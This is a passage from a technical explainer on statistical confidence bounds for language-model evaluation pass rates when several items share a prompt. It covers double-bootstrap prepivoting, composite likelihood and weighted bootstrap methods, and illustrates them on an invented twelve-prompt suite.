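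Prepivoting can sometimes repair a bootstrap that is wrong even in large samples. *Bootstrap Inference in the Presence of Bias* (2022) uses Beran's transformation to restore valid p-values for biased estimators. The method relies on the distribution of the bootstrap p-value not depending on the unknown bias, so that the analyst can estimate that distribution and correct for it. Prepivoting cannot repair item-level resampling this way, because the distortion depends on the intraclass correlation, which the resamples do not reproduce.

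When prompts are the resampling unit, the double bootstrap does detect a problem. The invented suite's bootstrap world is the previous section's population with a rare kind of prompt. Prompt 9 is missing from 35% of the outer resamples, and in most of those even a 95% bound stays below 10%, so the estimated coverage is 72%.

Raising the level hardly helps. Some resamples contain nine prompts without a pass and three with one pass each. An inner resample drawn from one of these reaches 10% only if all twelve draws are prompts with a pass, which happens about six times in 100 million. To cover enough of these resamples, the level must be so close to 100% that the bound comes from an almost impossible suite, one with eight or nine copies of prompt 9.

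A real run with 1,000 inner draws would not even find the 50%, because more than a tenth of the outer resamples would have no inner rate as high as 10%. Their u would equal 1, so the level in step 6 would be 100%. The bound would then be the largest of the outer rates, usually between 30% and 40% if B is 2,000, and it would keep rising as B grew. An evaluator who gets a level of 100% in step 6 should not report the result as a 95% bound.

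Loh gives an extreme example of the same problem, in which an analyst estimates the upper end of a distribution's range by the largest observation. Resampling can never produce a larger value, so the percentile interval misses the true endpoint at every level. The estimated coverage is correctly zero, but changing the level cannot raise it. In such cases, the analyst can still put the estimate to Loh's first use, which is to report it alongside the bound. For the invented suite, the evaluator could report the ordinary bound of 20% and its estimated coverage of 72%.

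### How fast the error shrinks

The theory describes coverage error by its order, the rate at which it falls as the number n of independent units grows. For a pass rate with shared prompts, n is the number of prompts. A short calculation shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose that an ordinary one-sided bound has coverage

0.95 + c/√n + smaller terms,

where the number c depends on the population, mostly through its skewness. In the bootstrap world, the same bound has coverage 0.95 + ĉ/√n, where ĉ is the value of c for the observed data. Calibration removes ĉ/√n, which leaves an error of (c − ĉ)/√n. Since ĉ is an estimate from n units, it typically differs from c by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The remaining error is therefore proportional to 1/n.

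Before prepivoting, a two-sided interval has less coverage error than a one-sided bound. Skewness makes one end miss too often and the other too seldom, and these two errors of order 1/√n largely cancel in the total miss rate. According to *Double-bootstrap methods that use a single double-bootstrap simulation* (Chang and Hall, 2014), a double bootstrap reduces coverage error by a factor of order 1/√n for one-sided intervals and 1/n for two-sided ones.

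| Starting interval | Order of error before | After one iteration |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided percentile | 1/√n | 1/n |
| One-sided bootstrap-t | 1/n | 1/n^1.5 |
| Two-sided percentile | 1/n | 1/n² |

If the number of prompts quadruples, an error of order 1/√n halves, an error of order 1/n falls to a quarter and an error of order 1/n² falls to a sixteenth. The 1/n² rate in the last row does not apply to an upper bound on a dangerous capability. Lee and Young show that in regular problems each further round shrinks the error by another factor of order 1/√n, and that suitably weighted resampling improves this factor to order 1/n.

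The orders describe how the error behaves as n grows but do not give its size at n = 12. They also depend on conditions that pass-or-fail data may not fully meet. The proofs use Edgeworth expansions, which refine the bell-curve approximation with correction terms in powers of 1/√n. These expansions work for smooth functions of averages when the data have enough finite moments and a sufficiently continuous distribution. An average pass rate easily meets the smoothness and moment conditions because it is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, but the continuity condition is harder to meet. Loh's theorem for the mean assumes a continuous distribution, and McCarthy and colleagues allow some discrete predictors in their regression but still need a continuous outcome.

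Because a pass rate moves in jumps, the coverage of its bound does too. In the suite with 40 independent items, coverage in the bootstrap world jumps from 92.0% to 98.5% as the requested level passes 98.2%, so no level gives exactly 95%. For n independent items with pass probability p, the most likely number of passes has probability of about 1/√(2πnp(1−p)), or 21% for this suite. These jumps shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the same order as the error that prepivoting is meant to remove from a one-sided bound. The general theorems therefore do not guarantee an improvement for pass-or-fail data, although the correction may still help, as it seems to with 4 passes in 40.

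Several items per prompt make the jumps smaller, because a prompt can score 10% or 70% instead of only 0% or 100%. But the suite's possible rates still lie on a grid.

### Simulations with independent data

Zrimšek and Štrumbelj (2024) make the broadest comparison of the double bootstrap with its competitors in *Quantifying Uncertainty*. They simulated samples of 4 to 256 observations from seven distributions, such as the normal, the exponential and the heavily skewed log-normal, and computed intervals for quantities such as the mean, median, standard deviation and extreme percentiles. They looked at one-sided limits at several levels because a two-sided interval can have the right total coverage while both of its ends are wrong.

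In Zrimšek and Štrumbelj's summary, the double bootstrap "consistently performs best". The abstract of an earlier version of *Quantifying Uncertainty* made a slightly weaker claim, with an exception for the smallest samples. They also reviewed simulation studies going back to 1981. Only seven included a double bootstrap, and in those it did at least as well as the other methods.

All seven simulated distributions are continuous and all the observations are independent, so the results are good evidence about averages of continuous measurements but weaker evidence about pass rates. BCa and the bootstrap-t did not benefit from their better theoretical error orders in the pass-or-fail simulations of *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*.

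Calibration depends on estimating the actual coverage, and Loh's simulations test that estimate. The table shows results for 90% percentile intervals for a mean, computed from samples of ten observations. Loh drew the samples from a smoothed version of the data instead of resampling the data directly.

| Population | Actual coverage | Average estimate of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83% | 84% |
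| Uniform | 86% | 84% |
| Mixture of two normals | 76% | 81% |
| Exponential | 79% | 82% |

In every row, the estimate is closer to the true coverage than the nominal 90% is. But it is too high for the mixture and the exponential, where coverage is worst, so calibration would tend to correct those intervals too little. The estimates also vary from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of four to six points. The variance of an exponential population is a harder target. A standard 90% interval from 25 observations covered it 64% of the time, while the estimated coverage averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. When a small sample misrepresents the population, the coverage estimated from it is also off, and a sample that happens to look well behaved leads to little correction.

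DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, show that calibration can change one interval substantially and leave another unchanged in the same dataset. They used blood counts of 20 HIV patients before and after treatment. Calibration left a 90% interval for the correlation between the two counts at 0.56 to 0.83. For a measure of the counts' largest joint variation, it moved the upper end from 2.56 to 3.08 and barely changed the lower end. There is no exact interval for comparison, so the example shows how large the correction is but not how accurate. DiCiccio and Efron note that bootstrap refinements such as BCa have brought less striking gains in small samples when the analyst assumes no particular distribution, and they consider the extra accuracy of calibration more worthwhile in that setting.

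The choice of starting interval matters too. In theory, the bootstrap-t is the better candidate, because dividing by the standard error brings it closer to a pivot. But McCarthy and colleagues found that its double-bootstrap version can be "erratic", especially in small samples. Some inner resamples have a standard error at or near zero, and dividing by it produces enormous values. In the invented suite, the standard error is exactly zero when a resample contains only prompts without a pass. This happens in about 0.16% of outer resamples but 1.8% of inner ones, because resampling twice loses more of the variety in the data. The percentile version never divides by a standard error. Peter Hall, who did much of the early work on iterated bootstraps, also found that it seemed to do better in simulations, though he didn't know why.

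In simulations for *dbs* (2023), a double-bootstrap command for the statistics program Stata, the extra computation had the clearest advantage when there were fewer than 100 observations and their variance was uneven.

### Cost and shortcuts

A double bootstrap with B first-level resamples, and M second-level resamples from each, computes the estimate 1 + B + BM times. Davidson and MacKinnon (2000), in *Improving the Reliability of Bootstrap Tests*, give the example of B = 999 and M = 199, which requires 199,801 computations. McCarthy and colleagues used 2,000 draws at both levels, which requires about four million.

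For a pass rate, this takes little computing time. Every resample reuses recorded results, so the evaluator does not run the model again. Each inner draw for the invented suite picks twelve numbers from a list and adds them up, which an ordinary computer can do millions of times in seconds. We can also skip the inner draws and calculate the distribution of the sum exactly, as in the examples above. Computing time becomes a concern when each resample requires fitting a statistical model, or when an evaluator wants to check the method's coverage. Checking coverage on 1,000 simulated suites with 2,000 draws at each level would take four billion inner draws.

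Common advice is to make B large, at least 1,000, and M smaller. Chang and Hall set M to 10√B in their simulations, which is 264 inner draws for 700 outer ones. An upper bound on a low pass rate may need more inner draws. With M = 100, u moves in steps of one percentage point, which is too coarse to tell a requested level of 98.2% from 98.9%.

A stopping rule reduces the number of inner draws without changing the answer. Suppose the evaluator wants to know the coverage of the ordinary 95% bound and has set M to 1,000. For each outer resample, the computer only has to check whether at least 51 of the inner rates reach p̂, so it can move on once it finds the 51st. In a typical resample that contains prompt 9 once, nearly half of the inner rates reach p̂, so this takes about a hundred draws. Resamples that fail the check take almost the full thousand. To find the level λ itself, the evaluator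 can repeat the check at a few levels or use Loh's interpolation.

The fast double bootstrap goes much further, making only one inner draw for each outer resample. Davidson and MacKinnon designed it for hypothesis tests. It pools the inner statistics from all the outer resamples and uses their distribution to adjust the ordinary bootstrap p-value. With B = 999, it needs 1,999 computations instead of 199,801. It also requires the test statistic to be at least approximately independent of the estimated distribution from which the resamples come. Many standard test statistics in economics meet this condition in large samples. A low pass rate is unlikely to meet it, because a suite with few passes has both a low estimate and little spread between its prompts.

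Chang and Hall proved that a single inner draw does not improve the order of a confidence interval's coverage error, because the quantiles from the pooled inner draws closely match those of the ordinary bootstrap. Pooling averages over all the outer resamples, which hides how the bound varies between resamples, and calibration depends on that variation. But a single draw is enough to gain the full improvement in order when correcting the bias of an estimate, because that correction depends only on an average over the inner draws.

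Their simulations agree with the proof. With 20 observations from an exponential or log-normal distribution and a nominal level of 90%, the full double bootstrap had more accurate coverage than the ordinary bootstrap or the single-draw version for each type of interval they tried. An evaluator who needs to compute a confidence bound faster should therefore shorten the inner loop with a stopping rule or an exact calculation, and keep enough inner draws to compute a separate u for every outer resample.

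## Composite likelihood for items that share a prompt

When the double bootstrap resampled whole prompts from the invented suite, it gave an upper bound of about 50%, because more than a third of its resamples lacked prompt 9. *Prepivoting composite score statistics by weighted bootstrap iteration* (Lunardon, 2013) describes a version of prepivoting that resamples with unequal weights. To test whether the true rate could be 25%, it weights the prompts so that their average pass rate is 25%, then checks how often resamples drawn with those weights give a result as extreme as the real one.

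Lunardon designed the method for composite likelihood, a way of analysing dependent data without fully modelling the dependence. The analyst multiplies simple likelihoods as if they were independent, then corrects the error bar.

### Why a full joint model is hard

A likelihood is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown parameters. For independent items, it is a product with one factor per item. For ten dependent items on one prompt, a fully general model needs a probability for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of passes and fails. If the order of the items does not matter, only the number of passes counts, but the model still has ten free probabilities to estimate from twelve prompts.

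Analysts usually handle this by assuming a shape for the distribution of pass rates across prompts, as the beta-binomial model of Bowyer and colleagues does. That model is easy to compute, but the overall pass rate and the correlation do not determine the shape. Suppose the overall rate is 10% and the intraclass correlation is 0.38. Under the beta-binomial model, a system passes all ten items on 0.5% of prompts. Suppose instead that it always passes on 4.1% of prompts and has a 6.2% chance of passing each item on the rest. The overall rate and the correlation are the same, but it passes all ten items on about 4.1% of prompts, eight times as many. Any two items on a prompt have the same joint distribution under both models, and twelve prompts are too few to tell the models apart reliably.

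The full likelihood can also be hard to compute. In the multivariate probit model, each item has a hidden, normally distributed score, the system passes the item if the score is above zero, and scores within a cluster are correlated. Cattelan and Sartori (2014), in *Empirical and Simulated Adjustments of Composite Likelihood Ratio Statistics*, call this model's full likelihood cumbersome because it involves normal integrals with as many dimensions as a cluster has items. If a shared prompt is the only source of correlation, each integral reduces to one dimension, and a computer can evaluate it quickly.

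In a crossed design, every prompt is paired with every attack method, so all the items are linked and the likelihood no longer splits into one factor per prompt. Network data have the same structure. In *Scalable composite likelihood inference for directed probit networks* (2026), each of n members of a network has two hidden effects, one as a sender and one as a receiver of links, so the full likelihood is an integral over 2n dimensions. Taking the links two at a time replaces this integral with two-dimensional normal probabilities.

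Bruce Lindsay defined composite likelihood in general form in 1988. One version, often called the independence likelihood, multiplies the probabilities of single items. Another, the pairwise likelihood, multiplies the probabilities of pairs from the same cluster. *An Overview of Composite Likelihood Methods* (Varin, Reid and Firth, 2011), the standard review, explains that the first can estimate only parameters such as the pass rate, while the second can also estimate correlation. Neither requires a model of how three or more items behave together, so it does not matter which of the two models above is true.

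### The score and the Godambe information

For a single unknown parameter θ, the score U(θ) is the derivative of the composite log-likelihood. It is the sum of one contribution Uᵢ(θ) from each prompt. The score has mean zero at the true value of θ because each factor of the composite likelihood is itself a likelihood, even though their product is not. The estimate θ̂ is the value of θ at which the observed score is zero.

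Two quantities determine the precision of the estimate:

- H, the sensitivity, is the expected value of −dU/dθ. It measures how steeply the score falls as θ rises.
- J, the variability, is the variance of U(θ) at the true value.

(This H has nothing to do with the bootstrap distribution functions H₀ and H₁ of the previous section.) Near the true value the score is roughly a straight line with slope −H. It reaches zero at θ̂, so θ̂ − θ is approximately U(θ)/H, and

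variance of θ̂ ≈ J/H².

The inverse of this variance, H²/J, is called the Godambe information. With several parameters, H and J are matrices and the Godambe information is HJ⁻¹H.

For a correct full likelihood, J equals H, so the variance simplifies to the usual 1/H. J and H differ for a composite likelihood because H adds up the information in the pieces as if they were independent, while J accounts for how much they repeat each other.

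### The pass rate as the simplest case

For the single-item likelihood, let θ be the pass rate and xᵢ the number of passes on prompt i, with k prompts of m items each. The composite log-likelihood is

Σ [xᵢ log θ + (m − xᵢ) log(1 − θ)],

and differentiating gives each prompt's contribution to the score:

Uᵢ(θ) = (xᵢ − mθ) / (θ(1−θ)).

The contributions add up to zero when Σxᵢ = kmθ, so the estimate is the ordinary pass rate. The sensitivity is H = km/(θ(1−θ)). Since prompts are independent of each other, J is the sum of the variances of the Uᵢ, or k × var(xᵢ)/(θ(1−θ))². In J/H² the factors of θ(1−θ) cancel:

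variance of θ̂ = var(xᵢ)/(km²).

This is the variance of the prompt-level pass rates divided by the number of prompts, which is the clustered variance from earlier sections. To estimate J, we sum the squares of the observed contributions. For the suite, the squared differences between xᵢ and 1 sum to 44, so the standard error is √44/120, or 5.5 percentage points, the same as Miller's formula gives.

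The design effect is J/H, because using 1/H as the variance gives θ(1−θ)/(km), the textbook formula for independent items. For the suite it is 4.07. Multiplying it by 12/11 to correct for having only twelve prompts gives the earlier figure of 4.44.

Northrop and Chandler (2023), in *Introducing chandwich*, demonstrate an R package for this calculation. It implements a proposal from Chandler and Bate (2007), in *Inference for clustered data using the independence loglikelihood*, to keep the simple likelihood and rescale it so that its curvature matches the clustered variance. Northrop and Chandler apply it to an experiment with 71 groups of rats, in which some rats developed tumours. The tumour rate was 15.4%, with a standard error of 0.86 percentage points if all rats were independent and 1.31 points after the correction. The ratio of the variances implies a design effect of 2.3. The correction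 widens the 95% interval from 13.7–17.1% to 12.9–18.0%.

### What pairs of items add

The probability of two passes on the same prompt is θ² + ρθ(1−θ), where ρ is the intraclass correlation. The probability of one pass and one fail is 2θ(1−θ)(1−ρ), and the remaining probability is that of two fails. The pairwise likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all pairs of items that share a prompt.

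The suite has 45 pairs per prompt, or 540 in total. There are 22 pairs with two passes, 64 with one and 454 with none. Two parameters are enough to match these three proportions exactly, so we can solve for them directly. The pass rate is (22 + 64/2)/540 = 10%, the same as before. The share of double passes is 22/540 = 4.1%, compared with 1% for independent items, and

ρ = (0.0407 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.34.

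This estimate of ρ is slightly below the earlier 0.38 because it lacks the correction for the number of prompts. Of the 22 double passes, 21 come from prompt 9. Without that prompt, the estimate is almost exactly zero, so using pairs does not make the correlation any easier to estimate from so few prompts.

When prompts have equal numbers of items, as here, the pairwise version leaves the pass rate and its standard error unchanged. It also estimates ρ, which is useful for planning the next suite. If prompts differ in size, the two versions can give different pass rates, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. In Nadaf's study of misaligned answers, some prompts had 150 answers and others had 12. Each larger prompt has 12.5 times as many answers as a smaller one but 169 times as many pairs, so an unweighted pairwise likelihood would depend almost entirely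 on the larger prompts.

For a prompt with m items, dividing each pair's log-likelihood by m − 1 makes the prompt's influence proportional to m, while dividing by m(m − 1) gives every prompt the same influence. According to Varin and colleagues, the first weighting suits items that are nearly independent, and the second is best when correlation within clusters is very strong. The choice of weights also affects what the pass rate measures, as it does with templates of unequal size.

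Composite likelihood can lose information because it ignores the full joint distribution. Simulation studies mostly find that the loss is small, but Varin and colleagues suspect that researchers are less likely to publish cases where the method does badly.

### Why the likelihood ratio loses its reference

In ordinary likelihood theory, one way to get a confidence set is to keep every θ that fits the data almost as well as the best estimate. The measure of fit is the likelihood ratio statistic,

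W(θ) = 2 × [log-likelihood at θ̂ − log-likelihood at θ].

If the model is correct and has one parameter, W at the true value follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. A 95% confidence set therefore contains every θ with W(θ) below 3.84, the square of 1.96.

With a composite likelihood, W(θ) is still about H(θ̂ − θ)² near the estimate, but θ̂ − θ now has variance J/H², so W is distributed approximately as J/H times a chi-square variable. In the pass-rate case, J/H is the design effect. A confidence set that still uses the 3.84 cutoff undercovers as much as the textbook interval does, with about 65% coverage at a design effect of 4.44.

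With several parameters, W behaves like a sum of independent chi-square variables weighted by the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J. The weights are unknown and usually unequal, so no single rescaling restores the chi-square distribution. Statisticians have proposed several approximate corrections. Some match the mean of the distribution, or its mean and variance. Chandler and Bate stretch the log-likelihood so that its curvature is right, and Pace, Salvan and Sartori (2011) rescale W using the score. For a single parameter, these corrections all divide W by an estimate of J/H.

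The alternatives to W also depend on J. The Wald statistic divides (θ̂ − θ)² by the estimated variance J/H², and the score statistic divides U(θ)² by J. Both have a chi-square distribution in large samples. In the invented suite, the different statistics disagree considerably about a true rate of 25%:

| Statistic | Value at θ = 25% | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, no correction | 17.4 | 0.003% |
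| Wald | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| Score, with J estimated at 25% | 4.6 | 3.3% |
| Likelihood ratio divided by 4.07 | 4.3 | 3.9% |

### Estimating J from a few prompts

H is easy to estimate because it is an average over many items. J is harder because it is the variance of a sum over prompts, so the precision of its estimate depends on the number of prompts. In the suite, the estimate of J is 44, and prompt 9 contributes 36 of that. If prompt 9 had had no passes, the estimate would have fallen to 4.9, and the Wald statistic for a true rate of 25% would have risen from 7 to 127. The earlier problem of a rare kind of prompt therefore affects the Wald statistic too.

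Estimating J at the tested value instead of at θ̂ avoids this problem but limits how large the score statistic can get. The estimate then sums the squares of xᵢ − mθ, which are large whenever θ is far from the data. The score statistic becomes (ΣUᵢ)²/ΣUᵢ², which cannot exceed the number of prompts, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. With three prompts it cannot reach the critical value of 3.84, so the test could not reject any rate.

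To measure the effect on coverage, Cattelan and Sartori simulated correlated pass-or-fail data from a probit model with 30 items per cluster, then computed joint 95% confidence regions for two regression coefficients and the correlation. They computed the regions twice, once with H and J estimated from the observed clusters and once with H and J simulated from the full model. The adjusted ratio in the table is from Pace and colleagues.

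| Clusters | Wald, from clusters | Wald, simulated | Adjusted ratio, from clusters | Adjusted ratio, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.1% | 91.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% |
| 30 | 82.7% | 93.5% | 97.7% | 94.7% |
| 100 | 89.6% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 95.1% |

The Wald region is far too small with ten clusters and still too small with a hundred. The adjusted ratio is conservative here, but an evaluator can't rely on that, because in the same paper's spatial example its coverage was only 87.5% with five independent replications and 84.3% with thirty. A single pass rate is easier to bound because J is then one number instead of a matrix with six distinct entries. In the best case described earlier, the clustered interval with twelve prompts has 91% coverage.

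Simulating J works well in both of Cattelan and Sartori's examples, and a few hundred simulated datasets are enough. But it requires a full model to simulate from, and the main reason to use composite likelihood for shared prompts is to avoid choosing one. The method suits problems where the full model is credible and only its likelihood is hard to compute. *Fast Stochastic Nearest Neighbor Pairwise Composite Likelihood for Massive Spatial Datasets* (2026) uses it for such a problem, and saves time by evaluating the score of each simulated dataset at the original estimate instead of refitting the model.

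Varin and colleagues mention the jackknife as a more robust option that needs no full model. For the suite's pass rate, the jackknife gives a standard error of 5.8 points, the same as the corrected formula. It also shares the formula's weakness when a suite lacks a prompt like prompt 9.

### Prepivoting without an estimate of J

Lunardon leaves J out of the statistic altogether. With n independent clusters, which here are the k prompts, the test statistic is the unstudentized score statistic, the square of the score without any division by its variance:

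Q(θ) = U(θ)²/n.

With several parameters, U(θ)² becomes the sum of the squared components of U(θ). Q is not a pivot, because its distribution depends on J. In theory a bootstrap should start from a pivot, and Lunardon acknowledges breaking this rule. The justification is that dividing by an unstable estimate of J to get a pivot may do more harm than good. Resampled values of Q already vary by an amount that reflects J, and prepivoting can reduce the remaining error.

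The bootstrap must show how Q varies when the tested value of θ is true. Resampling the twelve prompts with equal probability can't do this, since the true rate in that bootstrap population is 10%. Lunardon therefore gives prompt i a probability wᵢ, choosing the weights closest to equal ones that satisfy

Σwᵢ = 1 and ΣwᵢUᵢ(θ) = 0.

The second condition makes θ the true value in the reweighted population. "Closest" means that the weights maximise Σ log wᵢ, which is the criterion of Art Owen's empirical likelihood from 1988. The solution is

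wᵢ = 1 / (n(1 + ξUᵢ(θ))),

where the number ξ takes whatever value satisfies the second condition. Finding ξ takes a computer almost no time.

To test a true rate of 25% in the suite, we can replace Uᵢ by xᵢ − 2.5, since the common factor 1/(θ(1−θ)) makes no difference at a fixed θ. The conditions then give ξ = −0.162 and these weights:

| Passes on the prompt | Number of prompts | xᵢ − 2.5 | Equal weight | New weight of each prompt |
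|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −2.5 | 0.083 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| 7 | 1 | +4.5 | 0.083 | 0.306 |

The weighted average is 3 × 0.067 × 1 + 0.077 × 2 + 0.306 × 7 = 2.5 passes out of 10, as required. Only prompt 9 has a pass rate above 25%, so its weight has to rise from 0.083 to 0.306, while all the other weights fall. If every prompt had a pass rate below 25%, no weights could bring the average up to 25%.

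Reweighting also raises the standard error of a twelve-prompt pass rate, from 5.5 points under equal weights to 8.8 points. The Wilson interval adjusts its spread similarly, but it uses the binomial formula instead of the prompts themselves.

The observed suite has 12 passes, and we would expect 30 if the true rate were 25%, so Q = (12 − 30)²/12 = 27. We can calculate the exact distribution of Q in weighted resamples. About 4.5% of them have 12 passes or fewer and 5.0% have 48 or more, so Q is at least 27 in 9.5% of them. The two-sided p-value before any prepivoting is therefore 9.5%, which is higher than all four p-values in the earlier table.

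### The algorithm

Prepivoting adds a second level of resampling, as in the ordinary double bootstrap. For a 95% confidence set, Lunardon's procedure is:

1. Choose a value of θ to test. Compute each prompt's score contribution Uᵢ(θ) and the observed Q.
2. Find the weights wᵢ that make θ true.
3. Draw n prompts with replacement using those weights, and compute Q* from their stored contributions. Do this B times.
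4. For each of these outer resamples, find new weights on its own prompts that again make θ true. Draw M inner resamples with the new weights and compute Q** from each. Record u, the share of the M values of Q** that are no larger than Q*.
5. Let λ be the 95th percentile of the B values of u. The critical value is the λ quantile of the B values of Q*.
6. Keep θ if the observed Q is no larger than the critical value.
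7. Repeat for other values of θ. The values kept form the confidence set.

The final step inverts the test, so the confidence set contains every value of θ that the test does not reject. Because θ stays fixed within each test, the computer calculates the contributions once and then only sums different selections of them. It never fits the model to a resample, which would be slow for a pairwise likelihood with many parameters. Lunardon set both B and M to 3,000 and used a stopping rule to avoid most of the nine million inner draws.

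When a model has several parameters, replacing a correlation by some function of it can change the confidence set, because Q adds up squared components that may have different units. With one parameter, a change of scale doesn't affect the result, because it multiplies every contribution by the same number. The method also produces a joint set for all the parameters, such as θ and ρ, and getting a bound for the pass rate alone would take a further step. The single-item likelihood is therefore the better choice when an evaluator wants only a bound on the pass rate.

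### The claimed order of the error

Lunardon states that the difference between actual and nominal coverage is of order n^(−3/2), where n is the number of clusters. Quadrupling the number of prompts would then cut the error to an eighth. The argument starts from an ordinary bootstrap of Q, which has an error of order 1/√n because the variance of the score in the bootstrap population differs from the true J by about that much. One round of weighted prepivoting then multiplies this error by a factor of order 1/n.

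The second part comes from Lee and Young, and Lunardon's proof relies entirely on their theorems. Their weighted bootstrap uses the same kind of weights. An ordinary bootstrap round leaves some error because the resampling distribution and the statistic come from the same data and are therefore correlated. Suitable weights shift the resampling distribution to cancel this error.

The same idea also works when the analyst assumes a full model. In *Parametric bootstrapping with nuisance parameters* (2005), Lee and Young simulate from the best-fitting model in which the tested value is true. They explain that this works better because the fitted values of the other parameters are then approximately uncorrelated with the test statistic.

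These results are less reassuring for a suite of twelve prompts than the exponent suggests. The proofs require a continuity condition like the one in the previous section, which the 2005 paper states as Cramér's condition, and pass counts do not meet it. Lee and Young also report that even with continuous data, the faster rates were "not particularly apparent in typical practical settings". In their simulations with 8 to 40 normal observations, weighting did less to improve the coverage of upper limits for a variance than that of lower limits, but it made the upper limits vary much less from sample to sample. They recommend weighted prepivoting on theoretical and practical grounds, and they prefer empirical-likelihood weights among those they tried.

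### From a squared score to an upper bound

Q is large when the observed pass rate is far from θ in either direction, so Lunardon's confidence sets are two-sided. The one-sided upper bound below is an adaptation that does not appear in Lunardon's paper.

To keep the sign of the score, the evaluator replaces Q(θ) with U(θ)/√n, which is negative when the suite has fewer passes than θ predicts. Only negative values count as evidence that the true rate is below θ. At each θ, the one-level test computes the share of weighted resamples whose signed score is at or below the observed one, and rejects θ if that share is under 5%. The upper bound is the largest θ that the test doesn't reject. Prepivoting replaces this share with a corrected one. The evaluator recomputes the share for every outer resample, using fresh weights that make θ true, and the corrected share is the fraction of these recomputed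 shares that are at or below the observed one.

A cruder solution is to use the top end of a two-sided 90% set as a 95% upper bound. This is valid only if both tails are equally likely, and they can differ when pass rates are low and skewed. At a pass rate of 25%, the tails happen to be close, at 4.5% and 5.0%.

For a pass rate with equal numbers of items per prompt, the signed score is proportional to θ̂ − θ. The adaptation is then a one-sided limit for a mean that Lee and Young had already studied, with prompts as the observations. For continuous data, their theory gives this limit an error of order 1/n with one weighted level and 1/n² with two.

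At a rate of 25%, 4.5% of the suite's weighted resamples have 12 passes or fewer, so the one-level test narrowly rejects 25%. At 24% the share is 5.6%, so the one-level upper bound is about 24.5%. Applying the second level exactly corrects the shares to 4.2% at 25% and 5.2% at 24%, which lowers the bound to about 24.2%. At 25%, 1.2% of the outer resamples contain no copy of prompt 9 and so have no valid weights. The corrected share counts these as evidence against that rate.

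| Method, with whole prompts as the unit | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap, percentile | 20% |
| Clustered standard error with t | 20.4% |
| Adjusted Wilson | About 25% |
| Ordinary double bootstrap | About 50% |
| Weighted bootstrap, one level | 24.5% |
| Weighted bootstrap, prepivoted | 24.2% |

Most of the change in the bound comes from the weights, and prepivoting then moves it by only 0.3 points. Unlike the ordinary double bootstrap, the weighted version tests the value 25% directly, using a population where prompt 9 is common enough that few resamples leave it out.

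The method takes a moderate amount of computing. An evaluator has to repeat the whole calculation for each trial value of θ, but can find the bound by testing a value, moving up or down, and testing again. Lee and Young used a random search of this kind, the Robbins-Monro algorithm, with 1,000 trial values and about two million resamples in total, which takes seconds for a suite of twelve prompts.

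## Whether the coverage gain survives shared prompts

No published study seems to have applied prepivoting to language-model evaluations. The broad simulations that favour the double bootstrap, such as those in *Quantifying Uncertainty* and by Chang and Hall, used independent observations. When items share prompts, whether the coverage gain survives depends mostly on what the evaluator resamples at each level of the bootstrap. Assuming every prompt has the same number of items, we can derive the result for each choice and compare it with simulations from other fields.

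### When a second level can repair the first

Suppose that pass rates roughly follow a bell curve. Four standard deviations matter:

- σ is the true standard deviation of the pass rate from suite to suite.
- σ₀ is the one the original bound uses. At level λ, that bound is p̂ + Φ⁻¹(λ)σ₀.
- σ₁ is the standard deviation of the outer resampled rates.
- σ₂ is the standard deviation of the inner rates drawn from one outer resample.

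In the bootstrap world, an outer resample with rate p\* has the bound p\* + Φ⁻¹(λ)σ₂. This reaches p̂ with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(λ)σ₂/σ₁). Setting that probability to 95% gives Φ⁻¹(λ) = 1.645σ₁/σ₂, so the coverage of the prepivoted bound over real suites is

Φ(1.645 × (σ₀/σ) × (σ₁/σ₂)).

The coverage is 95% exactly when σ₂/σ₁ = σ₀/σ, that is, when the inner resamples misestimate the spread of the outer ones by the same factor as the original bound misestimates the real spread.

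*Bootstrap Inference in the Presence of Bias* proves a much more general version for large samples. Its theorem has two main conditions. The inner level must repeat the outer level's error, and the outer level must reproduce how the real data behave. In one example, a regression leaves out a relevant variable. Resampling whole observations makes the bootstrap variance too large however big the sample is, but the second level has the same excess, so the double bootstrap can still give valid p-values. In another example, which estimates a smooth curve, the plain double bootstrap fails the second condition and needs an extra correction term.

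### Items at both levels

If the evaluator draws single items at both levels, then σ₀, σ₁ and σ₂ all equal the textbook standard error s, while σ is √D times larger. Calibration therefore makes no correction. For the invented suite, coverage stays the same as with the textbook formula, at 78% for a 95% upper bound and 65% for a two-sided 95% interval.

Neither more computing nor a third level of resampling helps, and adding items to the same prompts makes coverage worse. With 100 items on each of the twelve prompts and the same intraclass correlation, the two-sided interval would contain the true rate only about 25% of the time. The bootstrap's own estimate of its coverage would move closer to 95%, because the bootstrap treats items as independent, and the average of 1,200 independent items follows a bell curve more closely than the average of 120.

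### Prompts outside, items inside

An evaluator can also keep the item-level bound as the starting point but draw whole prompts in the outer resamples. Then σ₁ is close to σ, while σ₀ and σ₂ both equal s, so the condition holds. The outer resamples vary about as much as real suites do, so calibration measures how far the item-level bound's coverage falls short under that variation.

The correction is hard to apply because it is so large. An upper bound requires a requested level of Φ(1.645√D), or 99.97%. A two-sided 95% interval requires about 99.996%, which leaves a probability of 1.8 in 100,000 in each tail. On average, a run of 2,000 draws would have 0.04 draws beyond each endpoint of that interval, and a run of a million would have only 18.

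For a plain pass rate, we can avoid the simulation. Each inner resample is 120 independent draws at a fixed pass rate, so its number of passes follows a binomial distribution, and we can calculate the tails exactly.

1. The ordinary 95% item-level bound reaches 10% only in outer resamples with eight or more passes. These make up 71% of the total, so the estimated coverage is 71%.
2. Resamples with two passes or fewer make up 3.1%, and those with three or fewer make up 7.0%. To reach 95% coverage, bounds from resamples with three passes must therefore reach 10%.
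3. At a pass rate of 3 in 120, the chance of twelve or more passes is about 5 in 100,000. The level to request is just above 99.995%.
4. At the observed rate of 12 in 120, that level corresponds to 26 passes. The upper bound is 26/120, or 21.7%.

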